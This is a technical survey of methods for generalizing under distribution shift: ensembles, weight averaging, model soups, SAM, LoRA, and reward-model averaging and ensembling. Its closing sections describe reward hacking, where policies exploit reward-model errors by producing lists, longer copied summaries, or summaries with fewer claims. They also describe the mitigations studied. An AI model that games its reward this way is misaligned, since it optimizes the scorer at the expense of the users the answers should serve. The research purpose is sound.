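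Taleghani and colleagues describe a study of grokking that comes closer to a causal test. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it begins to predict new data correctly. Pushing networks away from solutions with high relative flatness made this delay much longer. Manipulating neural collapse, the tendency of features from the same class to cluster tightly, did not. The experiment supports a causal role for flatness in-domain, although a penalty against flat solutions might also slow learning in other ways. The researchers measured when networks began to generalize but did not measure how well they performed on an unseen domain.

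## Spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

The copies of BERT that failed on HANS relied on shortcuts, or spurious features, which predict the label in the source data but not reliably elsewhere. An invariant feature, such as an animal's shape, predicts the label in every domain. How much averaging can help depends on whether the models learned the same shortcut.

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water and land. In the training data most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, so the background is a spurious feature. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds form four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group g:

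worst-group accuracy = min_g P(correct answer | group g).

Suppose a test set has 475 water birds over water, 475 land birds over land, and 25 birds of each kind over the other background. A model that looks only at the background is right on 950 of the 1,000 pictures, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains that worst-group accuracy indicates how a model would do if the hardest group dominated the test data. If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy cannot fall below this value, whatever the mix of groups. Unlike the sketches in PACS, all four groups occur in training, though two are rare.

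### When every model learns the same shortcut

Colored MNIST is a harsher test. Colour matches the label for 90% of the digits in the first domain, 80% in the second and only 10% in the third, where the link is reversed. A quarter of the labels are also deliberately wrong, so shape alone predicts the label only about 75% of the time. A network trained on the first two domains therefore does better in-domain by following colour, which is right about 85% of the time.

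Ramé and colleagues tested DiWA on this dataset. Models in the last column were selected on the target domain (the oracle), and those in the other columns were selected on source data.

| Method | Target: 90% | Target: 80% | Target: 10% | Average | Target: 10%, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 | 51.7 | 21.5 |
| SMA | 68.9 | 71.8 | 10.0 | 50.3 | 10.2 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 51.3 | 9.9 |
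| DiWA, restricted | 71.3 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.4 | 21.5 |
| DiWA, all 20 | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 10.6 |
| DiWA, all 60 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 10.3 | 50.6 | 10.3 |
| IRM, published | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 | 58.5 |

In the reversed domain, every method scored about 10% without the oracle, as would a model that follows colour alone. Such a model is wrong on every digit whose colour is misleading, so its worst-group accuracy is close to zero. Averaging does not remove this shared error, which is part of the bias in DiWA's formula. If 20 networks each give the correct class a probability of 0.1, the mean of their predictions is also 0.1.

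The network in this test had no pretraining, so the weights of separate runs may have been harder to average. The ensemble does not average weights, and it still scored 9.9%. IRM, which was designed for such shifts, reached 58.5% with the oracle but only 10.2% without it. Its advantage therefore depends on target data that a developer would not have.

### Many different shortcuts

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, reach a more favourable conclusion about combining models when the data have many spurious features. They argue that a combination of models relies on more of these features than any one model does, so each feature has less influence and does less harm if its correlation with the label breaks.

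Their example uses three classes: dogs, cows and camels. In training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. One network has learned shape and background, and another shape and fur. The test image is a brown dog on grass. The first network scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the second at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both networks misclassify the dog, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the top class is dog, which is correct.

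The theory extends this to any number of features. Each spurious feature matches the class perfectly in training. In a new domain, it keeps its link to a class with probability 1 − p and is otherwise linked to one of the three classes at random. At p = 0.9, it is linked to the right class with probability 0.4 and to each wrong class with probability 0.3.

Suppose a network uses two invariant and three spurious features, each with one vote. It fails if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which happens with probability 2 × 0.3³ = 0.054. If two point to one wrong class and the third to the other, the right class ties for first place. This happens with probability 6 × 0.3³ = 0.162, and the network loses half of these ties. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − 0.054 − 0.081 = 86.5%.

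An ensemble of two such networks that share no features has four invariant and six spurious votes. Apart from ties, it fails only if at least five of the six spurious features point to the same wrong class. Its accuracy is 97.3%, and simulations by Lin and colleagues gave almost the same figures.

Much depends on the number of classes. Take three independent features, each right with probability 0.4, and no invariant features. With two classes, a majority vote is right if at least two features are right:

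3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

Voting lowers accuracy because each feature is wrong more often than right. With ten classes, the vote can also succeed when only one feature is right, which has a probability of 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.432. If wrong votes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the two wrong votes differ eight times out of nine, giving a three-way tie that the right class wins a third of the time. This adds 0.432 × 8/9 × 1/3 = 0.128, for a total of 48%.

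| Three features, each right 40% of the time | Two classes | Three classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 35.2% | 42.4% | 48.0% |
| The same feature three times | 40% | 40% | 40% |

More features widen the gap. With 101 independent features, the vote is right about 2% of the time when there are two classes and almost always when there are ten.

The bias account and the account of Lin and colleagues therefore agree about Colored MNIST. Its networks all rely on the same cue, colour, as in the second row, and it has only two classes. Voting over different cues would not help either if each were right only 10% of the time. With two classes, averaging scores can never correct an example that both members get wrong, because the wrong class has the higher score in both.

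When networks learn different features, the accounts also overlap more than Lin and colleagues suggest. They assume unlimited training data, so networks do not vary by fitting noise, and they treat reliance on spurious features as a kind of bias that ensembles can reduce. But if the features each run learns depend on chance, the resulting differences between runs are variance in DiWA's formula. Their theory adds a reason for such differences to arise and explains how combining two wrong answers can produce a correct one.

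### Evidence from CLIP and coloured patches

Lin and colleagues looked for such corrections in WiSE-FT, which averages CLIP's weights before and after fine-tuning. On ImageNet and its five shifted versions, they counted the images that both the pretrained and fine-tuned models got wrong but the averaged model got right. Averaging weights can change some answers by chance, so they subtracted the number of images that both models got right but the averaged model got wrong, about 0.5% of each dataset.

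The corrections were substantial on all five shifted sets. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, they exceeded the averaged model's total gain over the better of the two originals, so the averaged model must have done slightly worse than that original on images that only one of the originals got right. The counts don't show which features the models used, but heat maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions suggested that the two originals relied on different features.

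Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST as a controlled test, with ten digit classes and 32 coloured patches in each image. In training, the colour of every patch identifies the digit. In the test, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability p. SingleColorMNIST is the same except that all 32 patches share one colour. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy in per cent.

| p | One colour: single network | One colour: ensemble of 16 | 32 colours: single network | 32 colours: ensemble of 2 | 32 colours: ensemble of 16 |
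|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 86.8 |
| 0.8 | 27.9 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 64.9 |
| 0.9 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 34.5 |

With one colour, ensembling does not improve accuracy. A network that followed colour alone would be right with probability 1 − p + p/10, which is 37%, 28% and 19% in the three rows. These values almost exactly match the measured accuracies. With 32 colours, the networks differ in which patches they use, and an ensemble of 16 networks improves accuracy by 8 to 16 points.

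The experiment confirms that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold, but the patches are independent by design, whereas real shortcuts can fail together. For example, a sketch removes colour, texture and background at once, which leaves fewer independent votes than features. Lin and colleagues tested only ensembles on these digits because weight averaging needs a suitable pretrained network and none was available.

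### Why a weight average can beat an ensemble

The theory also offers an explanation for why a weight average sometimes does better than the ensemble it approximates. Lin and colleagues model a network as two parts, one that selects features and one that turns them into class scores. Averaging the weights of two networks combines each part separately. A feature that both networks use therefore counts double in selection and double in scoring, which gives it four times the influence of a feature that only one network uses. In an ensemble, it has twice the influence.

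In the picture of the brown dog on grass, both networks use shape. If every feature has one vote, the ensemble favours dog over cow by 2 to 1 and the weight average by 4 to 1. The weight average does worse than the ensemble if the shared feature is misleading. For example, if both networks use the background and each also uses a different invariant feature, the ensemble is tied at 2 to 2, while the weight average favours the wrong class by 4 to 2.

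Weight averaging has the advantage over ensembling if the networks share mostly invariant features. In one calculation, two networks each used five invariant and 20 spurious features, and they shared four of the invariant features and one of the spurious ones. The predicted accuracy was 94.3% for a single network, 98.3% for the ensemble and 99.2% for the weight average. If the networks share no features, the ensemble and the weight average make the same predictions.

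Lin and colleagues conjecture that real networks meet this condition, because there are few invariant features to learn and many spurious ones. As indirect evidence, they combined CLIP with a version of it fine-tuned on ImageNet, and compared averaging the two models' weights with ensembling them. The weight average beat the ensemble on shifted versions of ImageNet, where both models should have learned the relevant invariant features. It was no better on datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food, for which a model learns few relevant invariant features from fine-tuning on ImageNet. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody measured which features the models shared.

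### Overconfident members

Adding the scores of models that rely on different features works poorly if one model's scores are much larger than the other's. If the first network in the animal example had scores three times as large, the sum would be 1.6 for dog, 1.8 for cow and 0.6 for camel, so the ensemble would wrongly predict cow. Fine-tuned CLIP has this problem. On ImageNet-A, its average confidence was more than 70%, but it was right on 37% of the pictures.

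Temperature scaling on ImageNet did not fix overconfidence under distribution shift. It also changes only the final scores, whereas weight averaging mixes every layer. Lin and colleagues therefore prevent overconfidence during fine-tuning, using mixup and label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. They then average the fine-tuned and original weights, and call the method BANG.

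| Fine-tuning method | Fine-tuned model, shifted sets | Averaged with CLIP, shifted sets | Averaged with CLIP, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.8 | 63.0 | 81.7 |
| Label smoothing | 54.3 | 63.9 | 82.1 |
| Mixup | 56.8 | 64.7 | 81.5 |
| Both | 56.6 | 64.9 | 81.6 |

BANG gains 1.9 points under shift, but the fine-tuned model also improves by 2.8 points, so better calibration may not fully explain the gain. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues scaled down the ordinary fine-tuned weights before averaging. Scaling only the final layer left accuracy at 63.0%, while scaling the whole network raised it to 64.1%. By their formula, however, scaling the whole network is equivalent to using a smaller share of fine-tuned weights in WiSE-FT, and they chose the best share separately for each test set. The control shows that the fine-tuned model had too much influence, but not that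 overconfidence was the cause.

### Worst-group results for ensembles

Lin and colleagues measure average accuracy over random shifts, so their theory does not guarantee better worst-group accuracy. In their model, all six spurious features can still indicate the same wrong class and outweigh the four invariant ones. The worst group often consists of the examples where relying on spurious features gives the wrong class.

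In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary deep ensembles help such groups. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos. Of the people in it, 15% are blond, and 6% of those are men, so blond men make up about 0.9% of the data. An ensemble of 20 ResNet-18 networks raised average accuracy from 92.02% to 94.04%, and accuracy on the protected male group from 9.44% to 21.80%. The figures for the male group must refer to blond men, since a model that misclassified most men could not reach 92% average accuracy.

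Ensembling raised accuracy by 12.4 points on blond men, the minority group, and by only 2.0 points on average. However, it removed 14% of the errors on blond men and 25% of all errors, so whether it favours the minority depends on whether the benefit is measured in accuracy points or as the share of errors removed. The ensemble still misclassified 78% of the blond men.

Ko and colleagues also compared the ten classes on which a single network did best with the ten on which it did worst. On CIFAR-100, across six network designs, ensembling improved the worst classes by 7 to 13 points and the best by 1 to 3.5. Part of this difference is probably an artefact, because some classes are among the worst for one network only by bad luck, and a second network would do better on them even without an ensemble. The CelebA result does not have this problem because its groups are fixed in advance.

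Ko and colleagues attribute the gains on the worst classes to disagreement between networks. They found that two networks gave different answers on a much larger share of test images from those classes. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, while accuracy on the worst classes kept rising with up to 50, which fits the variance account.

Ensembling doesn't always help the disadvantaged group most. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that ensembles of ten networks often widened the gap between two groups by helping one more than the other. Both groups still became more accurate, so worst-group accuracy rose.

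### SAM and neglected features

SAM might also reduce reliance on shortcuts by making a single network learn more of the available features. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) tested this by training a ResNet-18 with SAM or ordinary SGD. They then froze the network and trained a new linear classifier, or probe, on data in which all groups were equally common. The probe's error shows how well the network's features capture a property, whether or not the original classifier used it.

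| Probe error, % | CelebA: hair colour | CelebA: gender | Waterbirds: bird type | Waterbirds: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 10.9 | 20.9 | 11.7 | 21.8 |
| SAM | 8.7 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 19.7 |

SAM lowered all four error rates and cut errors on bird type by a third. The difference on Waterbirds backgrounds was about as large as the standard deviation over four seeds, so it could be due to chance. These figures are averages over balanced groups, not worst-group accuracies.

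Springer and colleagues trace the effect to SAM's uphill step, which weakens well-learned features most. Suppose the final layer gives an easy feature a weight of 2 and a hard one a weight of 0.5, and the uphill step lowers these to 1 and 0.4. The hard feature then gets a larger share of the update. The uphill step also changes the influence of individual examples, which for the logistic loss is σ(−m), where m is the example's score for the correct class and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

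| Example | Score before the step | Influence before | Score after the step | Influence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature right, hard feature wrong | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.18 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Easy feature wrong, hard feature right | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 | 0.82 | −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 | 0.65 |

SAM therefore learns more from examples that the easy feature already explains. Springer and colleagues added the two effects to SGD separately in an artificial problem with a simple linear feature and a complicated spiral one. Each effect helped the model learn the spiral, and together they matched a simplified version of SAM that perturbs only the final layer.

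They compare the change in influence with GroupDRO, which uses group labels to put more weight on groups with a high loss. The resemblance depends on whether the misleading feature is the harder or the easier one. On Waterbirds the background was the harder feature, so SAM should give more weight to birds on unusual backgrounds, as GroupDRO would. If the misleading feature is the easier one, SAM gives less weight to the examples on which that feature fails, whereas GroupDRO would give them more.

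Ramé and colleagues found that checkpoints along a SAM run make more similar mistakes, which seems to conflict with the idea that SAM diversifies features. Both could be true if each network learns more of the available features, because different networks would then have more features in common and less to gain from averaging.

### Comparison with methods that use group labels

Neither set of results shows an improvement over methods that use group labels. Ko and colleagues compare an ensemble with single networks on CelebA, and Springer and colleagues mainly compare SAM with SGD. Springer and colleagues also need group labels to build the balanced data for their probes. Retraining the final layer on balanced data is already a known remedy for shortcuts, so SAM's better features may add to such methods instead of replacing them.

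Differences between experiments can also be larger than the gain from ensembling. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports 57.6% worst-group accuracy on CelebA for ordinary ERM, far above the 21.80% that Ko and colleagues' ensemble reached on blond men. The network and training procedure evidently matter a great deal. On Waterbirds, the same baseline scored 69.1% with an uncertainty of 4.7 points, so confirming a small gain there takes many runs.

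Group labels help in choosing a model as well as in training it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* selects its hyperparameters and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. The paper also tests a weakness of methods that rely on these labels by changing the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds. Most of the methods it compares lost accuracy, while its own method, which allows for changes within a group, stayed robust. Group labels therefore protect mainly against the shifts they describe, and a developer facing an unseen domain may not know which groups to label.

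## Averaged and ensembled language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Language models look well suited to the same techniques, because developers routinely fine-tune many models from one pretrained network, and a shared start is what usually makes weights safe to average. It is harder to say what an unseen domain is for them, since pretraining covers so much of the web that a supposedly new kind of text may have been part of it. Three kinds of change matter most:

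- The text comes from a new source, as when a model trained on ordinary sentence pairs meets the trick questions of HANS.
- The task is new, as when a model fine-tuned to call software functions has to answer exam questions.
- The model that writes the text changes. During reinforcement learning, a second model, the reward model, scores the outputs of the model in training, the policy. As the policy learns, its outputs move away from the texts on which the reward model was trained.

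In the third case, training itself shifts the outputs towards ones that the reward model scores wrongly. Many published results on language models involve none of these shifts, because their test questions come from the same datasets as the training questions.

### Do fine-tuned language models stay connected?

Recent tests suggest that language models fine-tuned separately from the same weights usually stay linearly connected. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) fine-tunes a language model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses gradients, and separately with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score best. The paper mixes the two sets of weights in shares of 25%, 50% and 75% at each stage of training on a series of tasks. Accuracy did not drop markedly at any stage, and the mixtures often matched or beat both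 originals. However, three mixtures per pair give only a coarse picture of the path between the two models.

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) examines the path between a base model and models derived from it. It measures loss in nats, and an increase of 0.7 nats halves the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text. For instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell steadily on the way to the base model, by a total of 0.04 to 0.09 nats, with no barrier. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, interpolating only the last of its 16 blocks of layers produced a barrier of about 2.76 nats, and interpolating only the first produced one of 0.15, while the blocks between them produced none.

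Longer training breaks the connection. Two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with further pretraining, one on code and one on mathematics, failed the test, with loss rising by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along the path to the base model. The base model works well by itself, so the rise probably comes from combining its blocks with other layers of the specialized model. Developers therefore can't assume that two models are safe to average just because one was trained from the other.

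Models pretrained separately need an extra step because their hidden units may be arranged differently. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) rearranges both models to match each other and then finds usable straight paths between their weights, for language models of up to about a billion parameters. It leaves practical merging and ensembling to future work.

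Larger models may also be easier to average. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, report that random changes to the weights do less harm as models grow. Performance stays almost constant within a wide basin and collapses outside it, so they argue that ordinary fine-tuning within the basin should preserve earlier abilities. The loss still rises steeply in the worst directions, though, and fine-tuning meant to do damage moves nearly along them.

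### Soups and mixtures with the base model

In the original model soup study, uniform soups of small text classifiers never beat the best single model. Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Souper-Model*, found the same for much larger models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. They averaged five models with 8 billion parameters and, separately, four with 70 billion.

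| Accuracy, % | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the single models | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| Best single model | 72.4 | 78.6 |
| Uniform soup of all models | 69.8 | 68.3 |
| Uniform soup of selected models | 74.0 | 78.4 |
| Selected models with tuned shares | 76.5 | 80.7 |

The uniform soups beat the average model but not the best one. In Soup of Category Experts, Maiti and colleagues identify benchmark categories on which scores are only weakly correlated across models. They pick the best model for each category, try different shares for each model in steps of 0.1, and keep the combination with the highest mean score. The gains over the best single model are 4.1 and 2.1 points, but the search uses scores from the same benchmark on which these gains are measured, so it is closer to oracle selection than to domain generalization.

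Other benchmarks are a fairer test because the search did not use them. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter soup with three of the candidate models.

| Accuracy, % | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Long texts (LongBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE | 67.8 | 34.1 | 30.9 |
| xLAM | 28.5 | 33.1 | 24.4 |
| watt-tool | 56.0 | 34.2 | 22.7 |
| Soup of Category Experts | 64.0 | 38.9 | 24.7 |
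| TIES | 48.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 |

The soup beat all three models on MMLU-Pro by at least 4.7 points. On the other two tests it came second to ToolACE, which was 6.2 points better on long texts. TIES is a merging method that discards the smallest changes from fine-tuning and resolves conflicts in direction among the rest. At the setting tested, the TIES merge lost much of the models' ability, so a plain weighted average was the safer choice here.

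Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its starting point, as WiSE-FT does for CLIP, also helps language models. Training on human preferences can make a model forget abilities from pretraining, an effect known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) averages the weights of OpenLLaMA-3B from before and after this training. Among the many methods the paper compares, averaging gave the best trade-off between new behaviour and old abilities. The best mix differs between layers, so the paper also proposes setting it separately for different parts of the network. The old abilities are outside the fine-tuning task, but the model had already learned them in pretraining, so this is evidence that averaging prevents forgetting, not that it helps with unfamiliar text.

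*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT to mathematical reasoning, where a user can sample several answers to each problem. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K answers is right. If a single answer is right with probability ρ, then

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − ρ)^K.

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a mean Pass@1 of 0.5. With ten answers per problem, the first model has a mean Pass@10 of 0.999, while the second stays at 0.5 because it repeats the same answers. Early fine-tuning checkpoints are more like the first model, and late ones are more accurate on a single attempt. The paper mixes early and late weights to combine these advantages. After fine-tuning on a general reasoning dataset, the mixed model had a higher Pass@K on AIME24, a 2024 set of competition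 problems. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher Pass@1 with less data when it started from mixed weights. These are gains in the variety of answers, which classification accuracy would not measure.

Developers already use soups. Maiti and colleagues cite the technical reports on Meta's Llama 3 and a 2025 Cohere model as examples of averaging during fine-tuning, and note that Cohere combined models specialized in coding and function calling. This shows that averaging works at commercial scale, but combining known skills differs from preparing for an unseen domain.

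### Adapters and calibration

Full copies of a large model are expensive to train and store, so developers often train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. The pretrained weight matrix W stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices B and A whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable parameters, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. An ensemble can then share one large model and keep a separate adapter for each member, though it still has to compute each member's prediction.

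Averaging adapters takes more care. The average of two updates is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂), but averaging the thin matrices first and multiplying afterwards gives ¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂). The two results differ by

¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂),

which is small only if the adapters are close together. It is the same kind of gap as in the toy model f(x) = a·b·x. Averaging the products avoids the problem, but the result can have twice the rank and may no longer fit into one adapter of the original size.

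The results for language adapters are more about ensembles than weight averages. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tunes LLaMA-13B on multiple-choice commonsense questions. Its ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter. They also did better than ensembles that vary only the last layer or use dropout. Adding weight decay, which keeps the trained weights small, typically improved them further. These gains were measured on the same kind of question the adapters were trained on.

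*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compares its method with a Bayesian form of LoRA on SST-2, a benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The ensemble had better accuracy, log loss and Brier score, but a marginally worse expected calibration error. In most of the paper's experiments, which are not limited to text, a single model with LoRA was better calibrated than an ordinary ensemble of 16, and calibration could worsen when the rank was too high. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the adapter itself, which may prevent overconfidence by training fewer weights. Neither study shows that ensembles of language models stay calibrated when the text changes, as ensembles of image classifiers often do.

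### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

The evidence for SAM on text is mostly in-domain too, including its good results on language tasks in the broad comparison of flat-minimum optimizers.

Recent work has concentrated on making SAM affordable for large models. *Bi-LoRA* (2025) combines it with low-rank adapters, which is not straightforward. If SAM perturbs only A and B, the weight matrix changes by approximately

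B·ΔA + ΔB·A.

Perturbing a low-rank adapter's matrices, A and B, moves the weight matrix W in only a small part of the directions available to it, so a solution can be flat for the adapter and sharp for the full model. At the usual starting point, B is zero, so changing A alone has no effect on W and even fewer directions are covered.

*Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses two test settings. The first is GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks whose training and test examples come from the same datasets. The second fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a general instruction dataset and tests it on separate tasks, such as science and humanities questions. The second setting is closer to a change of domain, but judging any gain there would also require a comparison with weight averaging using the same amount of compute.

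### Why a policy outruns its reward model

Reward models offer a more direct test under shift. Developers usually train one on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, where people or another model preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻. Training minimizes

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. A lead of 2 for the preferred answer gives it a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Reinforcement learning then repeats three steps: the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

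The comparisons used to train the reward model stay fixed while the policy changes, so the reward model increasingly scores texts unlike those it learned from. It may also have learned to reward superficial features, because tired or hurried labellers tend to favour answers that are long, polite or full of bullet points. A policy can then raise its reward by exploiting these features without writing better answers, which is called reward hacking.

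Selecting the highest-scoring answer amplifies the reward model's errors even before the policy learns anything. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring answer then has an average error of +1.77. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection, and each time the policy moves towards texts that the reward model overrates.

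The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(policy ‖ starting model).

A large λ keeps the policy close to familiar text but also prevents useful changes. Picking the best of n samples moves the outputs by at most about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning typically moves them much further, so a reward model good enough for picking samples may fail in training.

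### WARM: averaging reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) applies DiWA's approach to reward models. The method, Weight Averaged Reward Models (WARM), starts with M copies of one fine-tuned language model, all with the same linear-probed final layer. It trains each copy separately on the preference data, with a different data order and slightly different hyperparameters, then averages their weights into a single reward model.

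Optionally, the copies can start from different checkpoints of the language model's own fine-tuning run, which makes them more diverse. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from one reward-model run, but this worked less well. They suggest this was because early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones too similar. On DomainBed, by contrast, averaging along one run brings most of the gain.

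The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. Versions of GPT-3 generated the training summaries, and PaLM-L, a large language model, labeled the preferences. The out-of-domain test used 92,000 pairs of summaries written by other models. Interpolating between the weights of two reward models gave accuracy at least as high as interpolating between their individual accuracies, so the models were linearly connected under this shift as well. All the accuracies lay between roughly 75.8% and 76.5%, so averaging two models gained less than one percentage point.

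Averaging also reduces the effect of wrong labels. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the averaged model reproduced far fewer of the wrong ones than an ensemble of the same networks. The averaged model was slightly worse than the ensemble on correctly labelled training pairs, similar or better on validation data, and better on the new summaries.

They explain this with a simplified version of Lin and colleagues' two-part model of a network, in which weight averaging favours shared features. Let pⱼ be the probability that a run learns feature j. With very many models, the feature's influence is proportional to pⱼ in an ensemble and to pⱼ² in the weight average. With a finite number of models M, its expected influence in the weight average is pⱼ² + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/M.

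| | Feature learned by 90% of runs | Feature learned by 10% of runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Weight average of six | 0.825 | 0.025 | 33 |
| Weight average of very many | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 |

A network can reproduce a wrong label only by using some accidental detail of that example, and different runs use different details. Averaging the weights nearly removes these details. The argument assumes a two-layer network whose features do not overlap, so it explains the direction of the effect but cannot predict its size.

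The gains were much larger once the reward models guided a policy. PaLM-L compared pairs of summaries and chose the better one:

- With WARM as the judge, the best of many sampled summaries beat a randomly chosen one in up to 92.5% of comparisons.
- A policy trained with an average of six reward models beat its starting model in 99.8% of comparisons after 3,500 steps.
- The same policy beat one trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model in 79.4%.

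The third figure is the most informative because every policy trained with reinforcement learning beat the starting model. It also shows that a small difference in accuracy can matter under optimization, which pushes the policy toward cases where a reward model is wrong. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the last four were less accurate.

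An ensemble of two reward models did worse than a weight average of two. Ramé and colleagues did not run larger ensembles because of the resources they require, so the result for six averaged models cannot be compared with an ensemble of the same size. PaLM-L also supplied the training labels, so the win rates measure how well the outputs match PaLM-L's preferences rather than people's. All the tests were on summarization.

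### Ensembles of reward models and the errors they share

An ensemble of reward models keeps each member's score, so unlike a weight average, it can lower the reward when its members disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a larger reward model to stand in for true human preferences. Ensembles almost always beat a single reward model. When 25% of the labels were wrong, picking the best of many samples by the mean reward still led to overoptimization, but picking by the lowest reward, or by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, did not. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

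Ensembles can also work when their members share most of their parameters, which takes less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trains one network with three final layers and reports about the same true reward as with three full reward models. One possible reason is that full models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are not very diverse either. However, an earlier comparison described in *UMM-RM* (2025) found that ensembles of LoRA adapters resist reward hacking better than ensembles that differ only in their final layers.

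In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues examined how much diversity matters. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time.

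Combining such models requires a common scale. The training loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so a model can add any constant to all its rewards for a prompt without changing the loss. Suppose one model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, while another gives A 1 and B 3. The lowest reward is 1 for both answers. If the second model added 10 to both its rewards, A would have the higher minimum, and if the first model did so instead, B would. The mean prefers B in every case. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the rewards of each pair towards a sum of zero. With this correction, the cautious rules were slightly better for small models on summarization, but the mean usually did as well as any other rule.

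When reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, the summaries picked by a single model won an average of 85.3% of comparisons with the starting model's. An ensemble of five models that shared their pretraining won 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining won 90%. The shared ensemble removed about 14% of the losses and the separate one 32%. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the reward models' errors. PaLM-2, which had not seen those data, also rated ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

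Separate pretraining gave the most useful diversity, but separately pretrained networks are not normally linearly connected, so WARM cannot use them for weight averaging. Aligning the networks first might help, though nobody has shown that this works for reward models.

Even pretraining the ensemble members separately did not stop reward hacking. After the policy was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. In one summarization task, the summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the post. In another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors. All or most of the ensemble members encouraged the same behaviour, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem.

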